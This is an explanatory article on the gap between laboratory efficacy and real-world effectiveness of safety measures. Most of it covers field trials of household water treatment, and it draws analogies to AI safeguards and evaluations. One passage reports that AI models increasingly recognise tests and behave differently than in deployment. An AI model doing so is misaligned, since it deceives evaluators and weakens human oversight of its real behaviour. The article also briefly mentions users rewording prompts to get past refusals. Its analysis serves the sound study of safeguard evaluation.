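# Why laboratory efficacy of safety measures overstates their real-world effect

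## What is the difference between working in a test and working in use?

A safety measure is anything meant to reduce harm, from a chlorine tablet for drinking water to a content filter on a chatbot. Developers usually test such measures under conditions they control, and the measures often work better in those tests than among ordinary people. Medical researchers have written about this difference since the 1960s, and field trials of household water treatment provide some of the clearest measurements of it. It also occurs with safeguards, the safety measures that developers build into AI systems or place around them.

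In a laboratory, a technician drops a chlorine tablet into a container of clear water, waits half an hour and finds nearly all the bacteria dead. A family with a box of the same tablets may treat its water only two days a week and drink untreated well water on the other five. Another laboratory test would confirm that the tablets work, but it would not measure how often the family uses them.

Solar disinfection, in which the user leaves a clear plastic bottle of water in the sun for at least six hours, had a similar problem. Mäusezahl, Christen and colleagues (2009), in *Solar Drinking Water Disinfection (SODIS) to Reduce Childhood Diarrhoea in Rural Bolivia*, report that the method had encouraging laboratory evidence and was being promoted in more than 30 countries, but had been tested in only three field trials. Two of those took place in highly controlled settings that ensured very high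 compliance. In their own trial, they promoted the method through the kind of community campaign normally used to spread it, and found only moderate use and no evidence of less diarrhoea among children.

### The terms

Six terms describe what happens between the test and the outcome. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Water | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How much a measure reduces harm under test conditions, when people use it as intended | A tablet kills nearly all the bacteria in a laboratory container | A filter blocks nearly all the dangerous requests in a test set |
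| Effectiveness | How much it reduces harm among the people it is for, under ordinary conditions | Children in villages that received tablets have fewer bouts of diarrhoea | Fewer people come to harm after a company turns the filter on for all its users |
| Coverage | The share of the people or systems at risk that have the measure at all | Six households in ten own tablets | One company's chatbot has the filter and a rival's does not |
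| Adherence | Among those who have the measure, the share of occasions on which they use it correctly | A household treats two of every seven containers it fills | A programmer reads one in three of the approval requests from a coding tool |
| Disuse | Having a measure available and not using it, from the start or after a time | The tablets stay in the box once the novelty has worn off | A parent never turns on the controls for a child's account |
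| Workaround | A way of getting a task done that avoids the measure | A thirsty child dips a cup into the untreated bucket | An employee moves to a personal chatbot account because the office version blocks a task |

Coverage and adherence are easy to confuse. A charity can bring coverage in a district close to 100% within a week by handing out boxes of tablets. But adherence depends on what each family does every morning after the charity's staff have left, and counting the boxes doesn't measure that. Similarly, counting the accounts on which a safeguard is available doesn't measure whether people use it.

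### Where the distinction comes from

Randomised trials, in which investigators assign treatments by chance so that the groups are alike, became popular in medicine after a 1948 British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. According to the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, they seemed at first to have one obvious purpose. By 1966, Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, saw two. Some cancer trials helped doctors choose a treatment for the next patient, and others helped them judge whether a drug was promising enough to pursue.

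A year later, two French statisticians, Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), took the idea further in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*. They imagined a trial comparing radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy preceded by 30 days of a sensitising drug. To find out whether the drug makes radiation work better, an investigator should delay radiotherapy in both groups until day 31, so that the drug is the only difference between them. To find out which treatment to offer patients, the investigator should start the comparison group's radiotherapy at once, as a doctor would. Schwartz and Lellouch called the first trial explanatory and the second pragmatic. The same drug could succeed in the explanatory trial and fail in the pragmatic one if the month's delay did more harm than the sensitising did good.

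The two attitudes also lead to different ways of counting people who stop treatment. In an explanatory trial, patients who withdraw may have been unsuitable from the start, so there is a case for leaving them out. A pragmatic trial counts them, since patients in ordinary practice also stop treatment. The James Lind Library account suggests this may be the first statement of what statisticians now call intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone offered a measure with everyone not offered it. The choice can change a trial's result. In the Anturane Reinfarction Trial, which tested a gout drug in people who had already had a heart attack, the original analysis left out some patients. When a statistician put them back at the request of the US drug regulator, the result was no longer statistically significant.

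Explanatory trials also differ in what they measure. Investigators looking for a mechanism tend to choose a short-term physiological or biochemical measure, which every participant can supply, over an outcome such as death, which few will suffer. Laboratory tests of water treatment use an even less direct measure, the number of germs, and tests of AI filters count blocked requests. Both counts are proxies for harm. Blocking more requests does not prevent more harm if the people blocked find the same answers elsewhere.

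Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane with three concepts: efficacy ("Can it work?"), effectiveness ("Does it work in practice?") and efficiency ("Is it worth it?"). The questions are a good guide to modern usage, but Cochrane used the terms differently. Berg (2021), in *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy Practice*, points out that Cochrane's *Effectiveness and efficiency* (1972) used "effectiveness" for what others already called efficacy, simply because Cochrane disliked the word "efficacy". Cochrane used "efficiency" for how a treatment fares in an actual health service, with its costs, staff and equipment. The three modern definitions may be slightly older than the book. In an interview for the *History of Health Services Research Project*, Kerr White recalled that a World Health Organization committee defined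 all three terms in 1970, as far as White knew for the first time. White was the committee's rapporteur and gave most of the credit to two colleagues, Sakari Haro of Finland and the French health economist George Roches.

Researchers now treat the two kinds of study as ends of a scale. In *Tempering implementation optimism*, Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe PRECIS-2, a tool trialists use to rate a study on nine points, including whether the participants resemble typical patients, whether staff made special efforts to recruit them, how strictly people must follow the instructions, and whether anyone monitors them more closely than usual. Few studies sit at the practical end on every point. Nilsen and colleagues warn that even studies of effectiveness often bring extra money, training and monitoring that everyday practice lacks, and that people may change their behaviour simply because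 they know they are being studied. Field results can therefore be too optimistic as well, though usually less so than laboratory ones.

A separate line of work asked what besides efficacy determines the benefit to a whole population. *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) introduced RE-AIM, a framework with five dimensions: reach, efficacy, adoption, implementation and maintenance. The E has since come to stand for effectiveness. Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019), in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, define the five as follows:

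- Reach is the number and share of the intended people who take part, and how far they resemble those who do not.
- Effectiveness is the impact on important outcomes, including unwanted ones.
- Adoption is the number and share of settings, such as clinics or schools, and of their staff, that are willing to start.
- Implementation is how faithfully staff deliver the programme, at what cost and with what changes, and how clients use it.
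- Maintenance is whether people keep up the behaviour for six months or more, and whether organisations make the programme part of their routine.

Reach and adoption together largely determine coverage. Adherence is part of implementation, and later disuse is a failure of maintenance. In AI, adoption concerns the companies that could put a safeguard in their products, and reach concerns the people who use those products. Reviews of the health literature found that researchers reported adoption and maintenance far less often than the other dimensions, and often confused reach with adoption. Neglecting maintenance matters because early results can fade. Glasgow and colleagues cite an evaluation of a computer-based tool for lifestyle advice in primary care. Clinics that introduced it with training and support did better at first, but their advantage shrank over 24 months.

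### The laboratory and the field in AI

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main laboratory tests that AI developers use. A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search for weaknesses. Other evaluations check before release whether a model has dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on such results. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

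In the field, after a model is released, ordinary users write half-sentences in dozens of languages, carry on conversations for weeks, and connect the model to email, web browsers and company databases that no tester considered. A benchmark would rate close to the explanatory end on the PRECIS-2 questions, because the developer picks the cases, there is no time pressure, and the safeguard is always switched on. Red-teaming is more realistic in one respect, since attackers can adapt to the system. But its results vary with who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues add that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

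They also report that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on them than they would in deployment. In a trial of chlorine tablets, the household rather than the tablet can recognise the test, and a family that treats its water on the day of the fieldworker's visit creates much the same problem. Bengio and colleagues list field-testing, which means studying a system in its real operating environment, as a complement to model evaluations. Releasing a system in stages, to small groups of users first, lets developers observe some real use before the whole public has access.

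### Kinds of safeguard

Five kinds of safeguard account for most of what ordinary users meet:

- Trained refusals: the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests.
- Filters: separate software checks what goes into the model or comes out of it, and blocks what it classes as dangerous.
- Approval prompts: an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, stops and waits for the user's permission before a risky step.
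- Parental controls: settings with which a parent limits what a child's account can do or show.
- Content labels: visible notices or hidden marks indicate that an AI system produced an image, a text or a recording.

Safety measures differ in how much they require of people. Refusals and filters are passive protection, which works without any action by the user, like the chlorine a waterworks adds to tap water. An approval prompt needs someone to read it. Parental controls need a parent who knows they exist and turns them on. A label needs a company to attach it, a platform to leave it in place, and a viewer to notice and understand it.

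Developers often combine safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. No single measure is fully effective, but together they reduce the risk substantially. The comparison holds for AI only to the extent that the safeguards are in use and fail independently. A user who switches to a product without safeguards avoids all of them at once.

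### Four sources of the gap

A safety measure can protect people less in use than in tests for four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, making a benchmark more realistic will not lead a parent to open the settings menu.

Unrepresentative tests mislead even when everyone uses the measure exactly as instructed. Solar disinfection, for example, works reliably only in fairly clear water. Before their trial began, Mäusezahl and colleagues checked storage containers and found water cloudier than the method's limit in about 11% of those in the control communities and 19% of those in the communities that would receive the method. A family with such water could put its bottles in the sun every morning and still drink live germs. An AI filter has a similar problem if its developer tested it on single questions in English but people use it in long conversations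 in Swahili.

Even when people have a safety measure and have switched it on, they may work around it or stop paying attention to it. Their motives are usually ordinary. Someone who has to wait six hours for treated water on a hot day may drink untreated water instead. A programmer who approves the fortieth request of the afternoon without reading it wants to finish the job, and so does an office worker who rewords a question until the chatbot stops refusing. Some users do mean harm and set out to defeat the safeguard.

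The work a safety measure requires is a major reason people stop using it. Cherukumilli, Ray and Pickering (2023), in *Evaluating the hidden costs of drinking water treatment technologies*, observe that people soon abandon many heavily promoted water treatments, and partly blame how experts choose products. The World Health Organization's scheme for household treatments ranks them by how well they remove bacteria, viruses and protozoa. Neither that scheme nor a UNICEF guide to household filters assesses in any depth the time and money that families must spend on them. In many countries the work falls mainly to women and girls. Households show more interest in treated water when they do not have to run the equipment themselves. An AI safeguard that someone has to find, set up and maintain also takes time and effort, though less, and a test with the safeguard already running leaves this out.

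Some incentives act earlier, discouraging whoever decides whether to adopt a measure. Cherukumilli and colleagues report that in sales experiments with real money, most households would not pay the market price for a household water treatment. Sellers therefore have little reason to stock one. An AI company that installs a strict filter bears the cost of running it and may lose customers whose harmless requests it blocks, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who will never know the filter protected them. The law seldom requires companies to adopt such measures. As of early 2026, most risk management initiatives in AI were still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues.

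## What happened when water treatments were given to households?

Laboratories rate a water treatment by its log reduction, the power of ten by which it cuts the number of germs. A log reduction of 2 removes 99% of them, 3 removes 99.9%, and 6 leaves one germ in a million. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality* give each household method a maximum, which skilled operators with instruments can reach, and a lower baseline for ordinary users treating water of varying quality. For bacteria, chlorine has a maximum of 6 and a baseline of 3, ceramic filters have a maximum of 6 and a baseline of 2, and sunlight has a maximum of over 5 and a baseline of 3.

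The organisation's scheme for ranking household products awards up to three stars. Three stars require a log reduction of at least 4 for bacteria, 5 for viruses and 4 for protozoa, which are single-celled parasites. Two stars require 2, 3 and 2. A product that meets the two-star standard for only two of the three groups gets one star. Few methods work well against all three groups. According to *Water Quality Interventions* (2022), a review by the US charity evaluator GiveWell, chlorine kills bacteria and viruses but does little against *Cryptosporidium*, a protozoan that often causes diarrhoea in poor countries. Particles in cloudy water also shield germs from chlorine.

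These figures all apply only to treated water. In field trials, the share of households that treated their water ranged from under a third to more than four fifths.

### Trials in which few households used the treatment

Mäusezahl and colleagues ran their trial of solar disinfection in 22 farming communities in Totora, Bolivia. They paired communities with similar rates of childhood diarrhoea. Officials then drew lots in public to decide which community in each pair would have the programme during the study and which would wait until afterwards. Over 15 months a charity, Project Concern International, held 210 events in the 11 chosen communities and made 4,385 home visits. It supplied as many plastic bottles as people asked for. The typical household in the study went to nine events and received 11 visits.

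Mothers kept daily diaries of their children's illnesses for a year. Children in the solar communities had 3.6 episodes of diarrhoea a year, compared with 4.3 in the control communities. The relative rate was 0.81, or 19% fewer episodes, but any true effect from a fall of 41% to a rise of 12% would fit the data reasonably well (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.12). The trial therefore could not rule out a useful effect. Mäusezahl and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall of a third, and later calculated that they would have needed a study 2.5 times as large to confirm a fall of 20%. They still suspected that any true effect was smaller than 19%, partly because the groups differed less in the share of days on which children were ill than in the number of episodes.

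Field staff who lived in the communities judged each week which families were using the method. They looked for bottles in the sun or ready to drink in the kitchen, and noted whether a family could offer treated water to a visitor who asked. By these criteria, an average of 32% of households used the method. Only 14% used it in more than two thirds of the weeks, and use dropped during the months of heaviest farm work. Yet almost 80% of households told interviewers that they used it. Some families apparently put bottles on the roof to avoid discussions with the charity's staff.

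*Effect of Household-Based Drinking Water Chlorination on Diarrhoea among Children under Five* (Boisson, Stevenson and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of 2,163 households in 11 city settlements and 20 villages in the Indian state of Orissa. Half received chlorine tablets, and the other half received a placebo that looked and fizzed the same but contained no disinfectant. The trial had the added strength of blinding, meaning that neither the families nor the fieldworkers who collected the data knew which tablets a household had received. Promoters visited every fortnight with a free box of 30 tablets, and the campaign included street plays, game shows and wall paintings.

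Fieldworkers visited monthly for a year and asked about diarrhoea in the previous three days. Children in the chlorine group had it on 1.69% of days, compared with 1.74% in the placebo group. The prevalence ratio, adjusted for siblings in the same household, was 0.95 (0.79 to 1.13), so there was no evidence that the tablets helped.

Fieldworkers also tested the children's water for residual chlorine, which stays detectable for a time after treatment. Households with real tablets reported using them at 51% of visits, but only 32% of their samples contained chlorine. A fifth of these households had no chlorine in the child's water at any visit. Reported use was higher in the placebo group, at 62%, and taste and smell may explain the difference. About half of the households with real tablets said the water smelled worse after treatment, compared with 23% of those with placebos. The high dose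 contributed to the taste and smell. Local water used up so much chlorine that Boisson and colleagues had to use a tablet designed for 20 litres in a 13-litre container, and 30% of the chlorinated samples exceeded the level that US health authorities recommend for acceptable taste and smell.

In a five-week pilot in a similar population just before the trial, 68% of households complied and the log reduction in faecal bacteria was greater than 2. In the full trial, the log reduction was about 0.4, with average counts of 50 per 100 millilitres in the chlorine group and 122 in the placebo group. Boisson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the difficulty of scaling up the campaign, which was not fully under way until the second quarter. The share of samples with chlorine rose from 14% to 47% during the year, so the weaker result was not due to households losing interest.

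The placebo group also showed why the common comparison between people who use a treatment and people who do not is unreliable. Children with chlorine in their water had 28% less diarrhoea than other children, but in the placebo group, children whose families reported using the inert tablets also had about a third less diarrhoea than children whose families did not. Families who follow instructions about tablets probably differ in other ways that protect their children. When Boisson and colleagues compared reported users of chlorine with reported users of the placebo, they found no benefit (a ratio of 1.02, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.30).

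Offering a choice of products did not lead to high use in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Luoto and colleagues (2011), in *What Point-of-Use Water Treatment Products Do Consumers Use?*, gave 600 households in poor areas four products to try for two months each: liquid chlorine, chlorine tablets, a powder that clears and disinfects water, and a ceramic filter. The products were free, and staff repeatedly explained the dangers of untreated water, but use of each product stayed below 30%.

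### Reported and measured use

Reported use was about 2.5 times observed use in Bolivia, and 1.6 times the use indicated by chlorine tests in Orissa. Politeness is a likely reason, since someone who has received free tablets and a dozen friendly visits may not want to admit that they haven't used the tablets. Interviews alone would have put adherence in Bolivia close to that of the most successful trials.

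Chlorine tests are better evidence, though they can also mislead. A positive test shows that there is treated water in the house, but a child may still drink from a neighbour's well. A family that treated its water can still test negative, because chlorine fades and dirty water uses it up faster. GiveWell later found fault with data from a chlorine programme it had funded, because workers had matched test results by eye to a colour wheel. Lighting can affect such readings, and the workers belonged to the organisation that ran the programme, so they may have read the colours too favourably. GiveWell's recent safe water grants include external surveys.

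### Trials in which most households used the treatment

High adherence is possible. In WASH (water, sanitation and hygiene) Benefits Bangladesh, researchers enrolled 5,551 pregnant women in rural villages and followed their children for two years. *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* (Luby, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) compares a control group with six groups that received water treatment, better latrines, handwashing stations, food supplements for the child, or combinations of these.

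Each household in the water group got a free supply of chlorine tablets and a ten-litre container with a lid and a tap. A local woman visited at least weekly for six months and at least fortnightly after that. The team had spent two years testing and revising the programme, and chose areas with little iron in the groundwater because iron uses up chlorine. This effort led to high adherence. Staff found chlorine in the stored water of 78% of the group's homes after one year and 84% after two.

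However, diarrhoea hardly changed. In the water group, 4.9% of children had had it in the previous week, compared with 5.7% in the control group, a ratio of 0.89 (0.70 to 1.13). The effect was weak partly because the figures included cousins in the same family compound whose own households had received no tablets. Among the children the programme targeted, the ratio was 0.80, but this was not statistically significant either (0.60 to 1.07). Latrines, handwashing and food supplements each cut diarrhoea by more than a third.

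In a companion trial in Kenya (Null and colleagues, 2018), a smaller share of homes had chlorine in their water than in Bangladesh, and none of the programmes, including the one for water, reduced diarrhoea.

A much smaller trial in eastern Ethiopia had a very different result. Mengistie, Berhane and Worku (2013), in *Household Water Chlorination Reduces Incidence of Diarrhea among Under-Five Children*, followed 845 children in 36 rural neighbourhoods for 16 weeks. Local women gave half of the neighbourhoods free liquid chlorine and showed families how to use it. At the weekly visits, about 80% of water samples contained enough chlorine. Two unannounced checks found it in 76% and 77% of homes, so families were not treating their water only for the scheduled visits. Children in the chlorine group had 4.5 new episodes of diarrhoea per 100 weeks of observation, against 10.4 in the control group.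 After adjustment, the rate ratio was 0.42 (0.36 to 0.48), a 58% lower rate.

| Trial | Treatment | Reported use | Measured use | Diarrhoea relative to control group (95% interval) | Families blinded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia, Mäusezahl and colleagues | Sunlight | Almost 80% | 32% | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.12) | No |
| Orissa, Boisson and colleagues | Chlorine tablets | 51% | 32% | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.13) | Yes |
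| Bangladesh, Luby and colleagues | Chlorine tablets and container | Not given | 78–84% | 0.89 (0.70 to 1.13) | No |
| Ethiopia, Mengistie and colleagues | Liquid chlorine | Not given | About 80% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.48) | No |

Models of infection suggest that low adherence sharply reduces the benefit of clean water, but adherence alone cannot explain the results in this table. Families in Bangladesh and Ethiopia had chlorine in their water about equally often, yet the results were very different. Earlier trials of solar disinfection are also hard to explain by use alone. Mäusezahl and colleagues cite two trials among the Maasai, whose elders promoted the method and reportedly secured full compliance. Diarrhoea fell by only 16% in one and 10% in the other. In Vellore, India, it fell by 36%, although 86% of users also drank untreated water.

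Local conditions probably account for some of the differences. Treated water can prevent only the diarrhoea that dirty water causes. In Ethiopia, about four in five households had *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, in their stored water at the start. In Bangladesh, diarrhoea was unusually rare. Luby and colleagues report that an earlier trial of the same tablets and container found a 36% fall in diarrhoea in nearby communities where it was almost twice as common. Children also pick up germs from hands, food and soil, and in Bolivia faeces were visible in about 60% of the yards.

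The Ethiopian trial was also short, and its families knew what they were receiving. As a precaution, Mengistie and colleagues used different people to distribute the chlorine and collect the data, and the data collectors did not know the study's purpose. The water almost certainly became cleaner, since 16.5% of the chlorine group's samples contained *E. coli* at the end, compared with 65% of the control group's. The 58% fall in diarrhoea is less certain because it is based on what mothers told visitors each week.

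### Why open and blinded trials disagree

Open trials of household water treatment, in which participants know which treatment they have, usually find 30 to 40% less diarrhoea, while blinded trials find almost no difference. Clasen and Boisson (2015), in *Assessing the Health Impact of Water Quality Interventions in Low-Income Settings*, cite a review in which the pooled relative risk was 0.55 (0.44 to 0.68) in open trials and 0.94 (0.84 to 1.06) in blinded ones. The 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the causes of illness and death worldwide, relied on blinded trials and concluded that drinking water quality was not a risk factor for diarrhoea. Researchers assembled by the World Health Organization then pooled both kinds of trial and found a protective effect. The 2013 edition used their results without explaining the change.

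Biased reporting is the most obvious possible explanation. Most of these trials measure diarrhoea by what carers remember and choose to mention, and a mother grateful for free tablets may play down a mild case. In a blinded trial, this gratitude affects both groups equally, and in Orissa 71% of households in each group guessed that they had the real tablets. There was some sign of bias in Bolivia, where children in the solar communities were also reported to have less coughing and eye irritation. Mäusezahl and colleagues think the programme's hygiene lessons could have caused this, but so could biased reports. Boisson and colleagues add that some open trials found less diarrhoea even though only about 30% of households used the treatment, no more than in Orissa.

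The blinded trials also have weaknesses. Half of the ten took place in high-income countries, with water that met international standards or probably did, so a treatment had little to remove. Use of the treatment was low in some of the others. In Clasen and Boisson's trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the placebo was a sham filter that had no effect in the laboratory but removed 90% of faecal bacteria in people's homes, probably because a film of microbes had built up inside it. The control group was therefore drinking partly treated water.

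The Orissa trial is harder to dismiss, since it was about ten times the size of earlier blinded trials in poor countries and the wells were contaminated. Boisson and colleagues argue that low use cannot be the whole explanation, because even people who reported using the chlorine had no less diarrhoea than those who reported using the placebo. But only 60% of the water samples from reported users of the real tablets contained chlorine, and children had diarrhoea on fewer than half as many days as the trial's planners had assumed, which made any effect harder to detect.

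Neither explanation fully accounts for the results of WASH Benefits Bangladesh, an open trial with high use that found little benefit from water treatment but large benefits from all the other programmes. Luby and colleagues think it unlikely that families would have under-reported diarrhoea out of politeness in every group except the water group. They also asked about bruises and grazes, which none of the programmes should affect, and found no difference between the groups.

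It seems most likely that biased reporting accounts for some of the effect measured in the open trials, but not all of it. Clasen and Boisson cite reviews, mostly of drug trials, in which a lack of blinding inflated subjective outcomes by around 30%. A correction of that size would reduce the open trials' 45% fall in diarrhoea to between 20 and 30%, depending on how one applies it. But Clasen and Boisson warn that nobody knows whether a figure from drug trials is right for water treatment.

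Clasen and Boisson object to relying on blinded trials mainly on ethical grounds. Before the Orissa trial began, 44% of households said they treated their water, mostly by boiling it. Staff explained that half of the tablets would do nothing and urged everyone to continue with their usual methods, but reported boiling still fell by about a third over the year as families switched to the tablets. Some households in the placebo group had apparently given up an effective treatment for tablets that did nothing. Clasen and Boisson conclude that researchers should not use placebos in such places unless they can be sure that the control group will not take more risks as a result.

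They stress that, despite this, blinded trials are a valid measure of what a treatment does. We can learn less from them about the effect of a public programme. If families who receive chlorine stop boiling their water, the programme's effect includes the loss of that protection, so they should be compared with families who still boil. Comparing them with a placebo group that has also stopped boiling hides the loss.

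Clasen and Boisson prefer open trials with objective outcomes. Researchers can test stool for germs or blood for antibodies, or they can weigh and measure children. But stool tests are expensive and often fail to identify a germ, taking blood is intrusive, and poor growth has many causes besides dirty water.

### Did water treatment prevent deaths?

A parent is very unlikely to forget or misreport the death of a child, but deaths are too rare for most single trials to detect an effect. In the Orissa study, only three children under five died, two of them in accidents. Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) therefore combined many trials in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*. They identified 52 randomised trials of water treatment in low- and middle-income countries and asked the researchers for any records of deaths, including unpublished ones. The newest version of their analysis includes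 data from 18 trials. The odds of a child dying before the age of five were 24% lower in the treatment groups (odds ratio 0.76, 0.63 to 0.93). A second statistical method gave a reduction of 27%. Allowing for differences between places, they expect a reduction of 23% in a new study.

Such percentages are based on few deaths. In the first version, which included 15 trials, Kremer and colleagues counted 170 deaths among 11,701 children in the treatment groups and 339 among 13,599 in the control groups. Only one of those trials was blinded, but blinding matters much less for deaths than for diarrhoea.

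The estimate comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, so the treatment groups include children whose families never used the tablets. If the estimate is right, water treatment prevented a substantial share of child deaths even though many families used it irregularly or not at all.

The fall in deaths is surprisingly large. According to GiveWell, chlorination reduces diarrhoea by about 23% in poor countries, and gut infections cause about 14.5% of deaths among young children in the poorest ones. Multiplying the two gives an expected fall in deaths of only 3.3%. One possible reason for the difference is that repeated diarrhoea leaves children malnourished and less able to survive other diseases, such as pneumonia. There is some historical support for this, since deaths from respiratory infections also seem to have fallen when cities in the United States and Europe cleaned up their water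 a century ago. The modern trials support the idea less clearly, because most that measured children's growth found no improvement.

Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024), in *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*, welcome Kremer and colleagues' attempt to measure deaths directly but have major concerns about how they did it. Sharma Waddington and Masset had published a similar review the year before, covering sanitation and hygiene as well as water. They name two small, apparently eligible trials that the analysis omits, both with higher death rates in the treatment group. The odds ratios for half of the included trials also changed noticeably between drafts, and the result for chlorination alone became statistically significant in the second. The reviewers ask for an explanation of the changes but do not claim they were wrong.

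They also question whether the result can be attributed to water treatment. Some of the trials combined it with cleaner cookstoves, sanitation or lessons in food hygiene, any of which might save lives. Many also involved frequent visits from outsiders, which could make people use a treatment more consistently than they would in an ordinary programme. The analysis found no significant effect on deaths in trials that lasted more than a year. It also didn't find the strong link between adherence and deaths that one would expect if clean water was responsible. Sharma Waddington and Masset attribute this to the fact that adherence is hard to measure, and there were also too few trials to test the link reliably.

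GiveWell had concerns of its own about an earlier draft and made a narrower estimate. It kept only trials that used chlorine without filters or other water treatments and lasted at least a year. It also left out *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*, a Kenyan study of chlorine dispensers by Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, which reported 63% fewer child deaths. GiveWell considers that effect implausibly large. Five trials remained, and three big ones, including those in Bangladesh and Kenya, carry almost all the weight. Together the five suggest that chlorination reduces child deaths by about 14%, but the interval runs from a fall of 32% to a rise of 10%. GiveWell then lowers the figure, partly because many of the trials provided extras such as safe storage containers. Its best guess is a reduction of 6 to 11%, depending on the programme and the place.

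The lower figure seems safer to plan with because it comes from longer trials of the treatment most programmes would provide, and it allows for the extras. But it rests partly on judgement, and the trials alone cannot rule out zero effect. GiveWell accepts some effect because diarrhoea kills many young children and there is stronger evidence that chlorine reduces diarrhoea.

Chlorine is so cheap that it can be a good use of money even if many households ignore it. Kremer and colleagues estimate that three ways of providing it cost between $28 and $72 for each year of healthy life gained. Sharma Waddington and Masset point out that Kremer and colleagues give no range of uncertainty for these figures, and that one of the team sits on the board of Evidence Action, the charity that supplied some of the cost data. If the true fall in deaths is only a third as large as Kremer and colleagues expect,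 which would put it within GiveWell's range, the cost would roughly triple to between about $85 and $215, still a low price for a year of healthy life.

A trial designed to count deaths could settle the matter. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley — In-Line Chlorination Research* (2025) explains a $2.1 million grant for studies of automatic chlorination in Nigeria and India, made partly to find out whether such a trial is feasible. Meanwhile, GiveWell has been asking experts to forecast what one would find. When it commissioned the first forecasts, it thought there was a 40% chance that the experts' combined estimate would differ from its own by at least a fifth (GiveWell, *Forecasting Research Institute — Soliciting Expert Forecasts on the Mortality Effect*, 2025).

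## How much protection is lost when a measure is used only part of the time?

The trials recorded how often families treated their water and how often their children fell ill, but they could not show how much more illness a family would have prevented by treating a little more of its water. Researchers estimate this with models based on the germs a person still swallows.

### The germs that remain

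Suppose someone treats a share A of the water they drink and drinks the rest untreated. A is their adherence, measured here by volume. A treatment with a log reduction of L leaves 10^(−L) of the germs alive. The share of the original exposure that remains, R, is then

R = (1 − A) + A × 10^(−L)

With 90% adherence, meaning that 90% of the water a person drinks is treated, a 6-log device, which lets through one germ in a million, leaves 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or 10.0%, of the exposure. The first term is the exposure from untreated water, and the second is the exposure from germs that survive treatment. A 2-log device, which lets through one germ in a hundred, leaves 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. In the laboratory the 2-log device leaves 10,000 times as many germs, but at 90% adherence its user swallows only 9% more.

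| Share of water treated | Exposure left by a 2-log device | Exposure left by a 6-log device |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.0% |

A 2-log water treatment device eliminates 99% of germs, and a 6-log device eliminates 99.9999%. But someone who always uses the 2-log device swallows a tenth as many germs as someone who uses the 6-log device for only 90% of their water. Even with a perfect device, a person who treats 90% of their water can't achieve an overall log reduction of more than 1, and a person who treats half can't achieve more than 0.3.

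Bivins, Beetsch and colleagues, in *Selecting Household Water Treatment Options on the Basis of World Health Organization*, give the example of a person who drinks a litre a day from a source with 100 rotaviruses per litre and treats half of it with a 3-log device. The treated half contains 0.05 rotaviruses and the untreated half contains 50, so the day's dose is 50.05, and a perfect device would reduce it only to 50.

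A stronger device therefore helps much more than a weaker one only if the untreated share of drinking water is about as small as the share of germs the weaker device leaves alive. For a 2-log device that is 1%, or about two teaspoons from a litre a day. Bivins and colleagues found something similar when they modelled the World Health Organization's star ratings. Below 99% adherence, two-star and three-star products prevented almost the same amount of disease. Three-star products had an advantage mainly when the water was very dirty, with at least ten germs of each kind per litre, and people drank only treated water. They think this could happen in an outbreak, when people are more aware of the danger.

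### From germs to illness

Swallowing 10% of the germs does not necessarily mean having 10% of the illness. Brown and Clasen (2012), in *High Adherence Is Necessary to Realize Health Gains from Water Quality Interventions*, modelled the steps in between, mostly with the World Health Organization's standard methods and values:

1. Germs per litre: they chose average levels from 0.0001 to 1 per litre of untreated water for each of three germs, the bacterium *Campylobacter*, rotavirus and the parasite *Cryptosporidium*.
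2. Dose: from the log reduction, the adherence and the litres a person drinks, they calculated how many germs the person swallows each day.
3. Infection: published curves gave the chance p that this dose causes an infection that day. The chance of at least one infection in a year is then 1 − (1 − p)^365.
4. Illness: they assumed that 30% of people infected with *Campylobacter* get diarrhoea, 50% of those with rotavirus and 70% of those with *Cryptosporidium*.
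5. Healthy life years lost: they multiplied the cases by the average loss per case, which counts both early death and time spent ill, and by the share of people who are susceptible. That share was 6% for rotavirus and 100% for the other two.

A treatment's benefit is the years lost without it minus the years lost with it. Brown and Clasen ran each version of the model 10,000 times, drawing some inputs at random from a plausible range.

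In water with an average of 0.1 germs of each kind per litre, a weak treatment (1 to 2 log reduction) that people used for 91 to 100% of their water saved 363 years of healthy life per 100,000 people each year. A strong treatment (3 to 6 log reduction) that people used for 50 to 70% of their water saved 68, less than a fifth as many, because they used it less.

How much a lapse matters depends on the quality of the water. The next table gives Brown and Clasen's results for a 6-log device and a person who drinks a litre a day. These results come from a simpler version of the model with fixed inputs, so the totals differ from the averages above.

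| Germs of each kind per litre | Years averted at 100% adherence | At 90% | At 50% | Benefit lost between 100% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,680 | 69 | 5 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1,618 | 278 | 31 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 1,339 | 1,049 | 349 | 22% |
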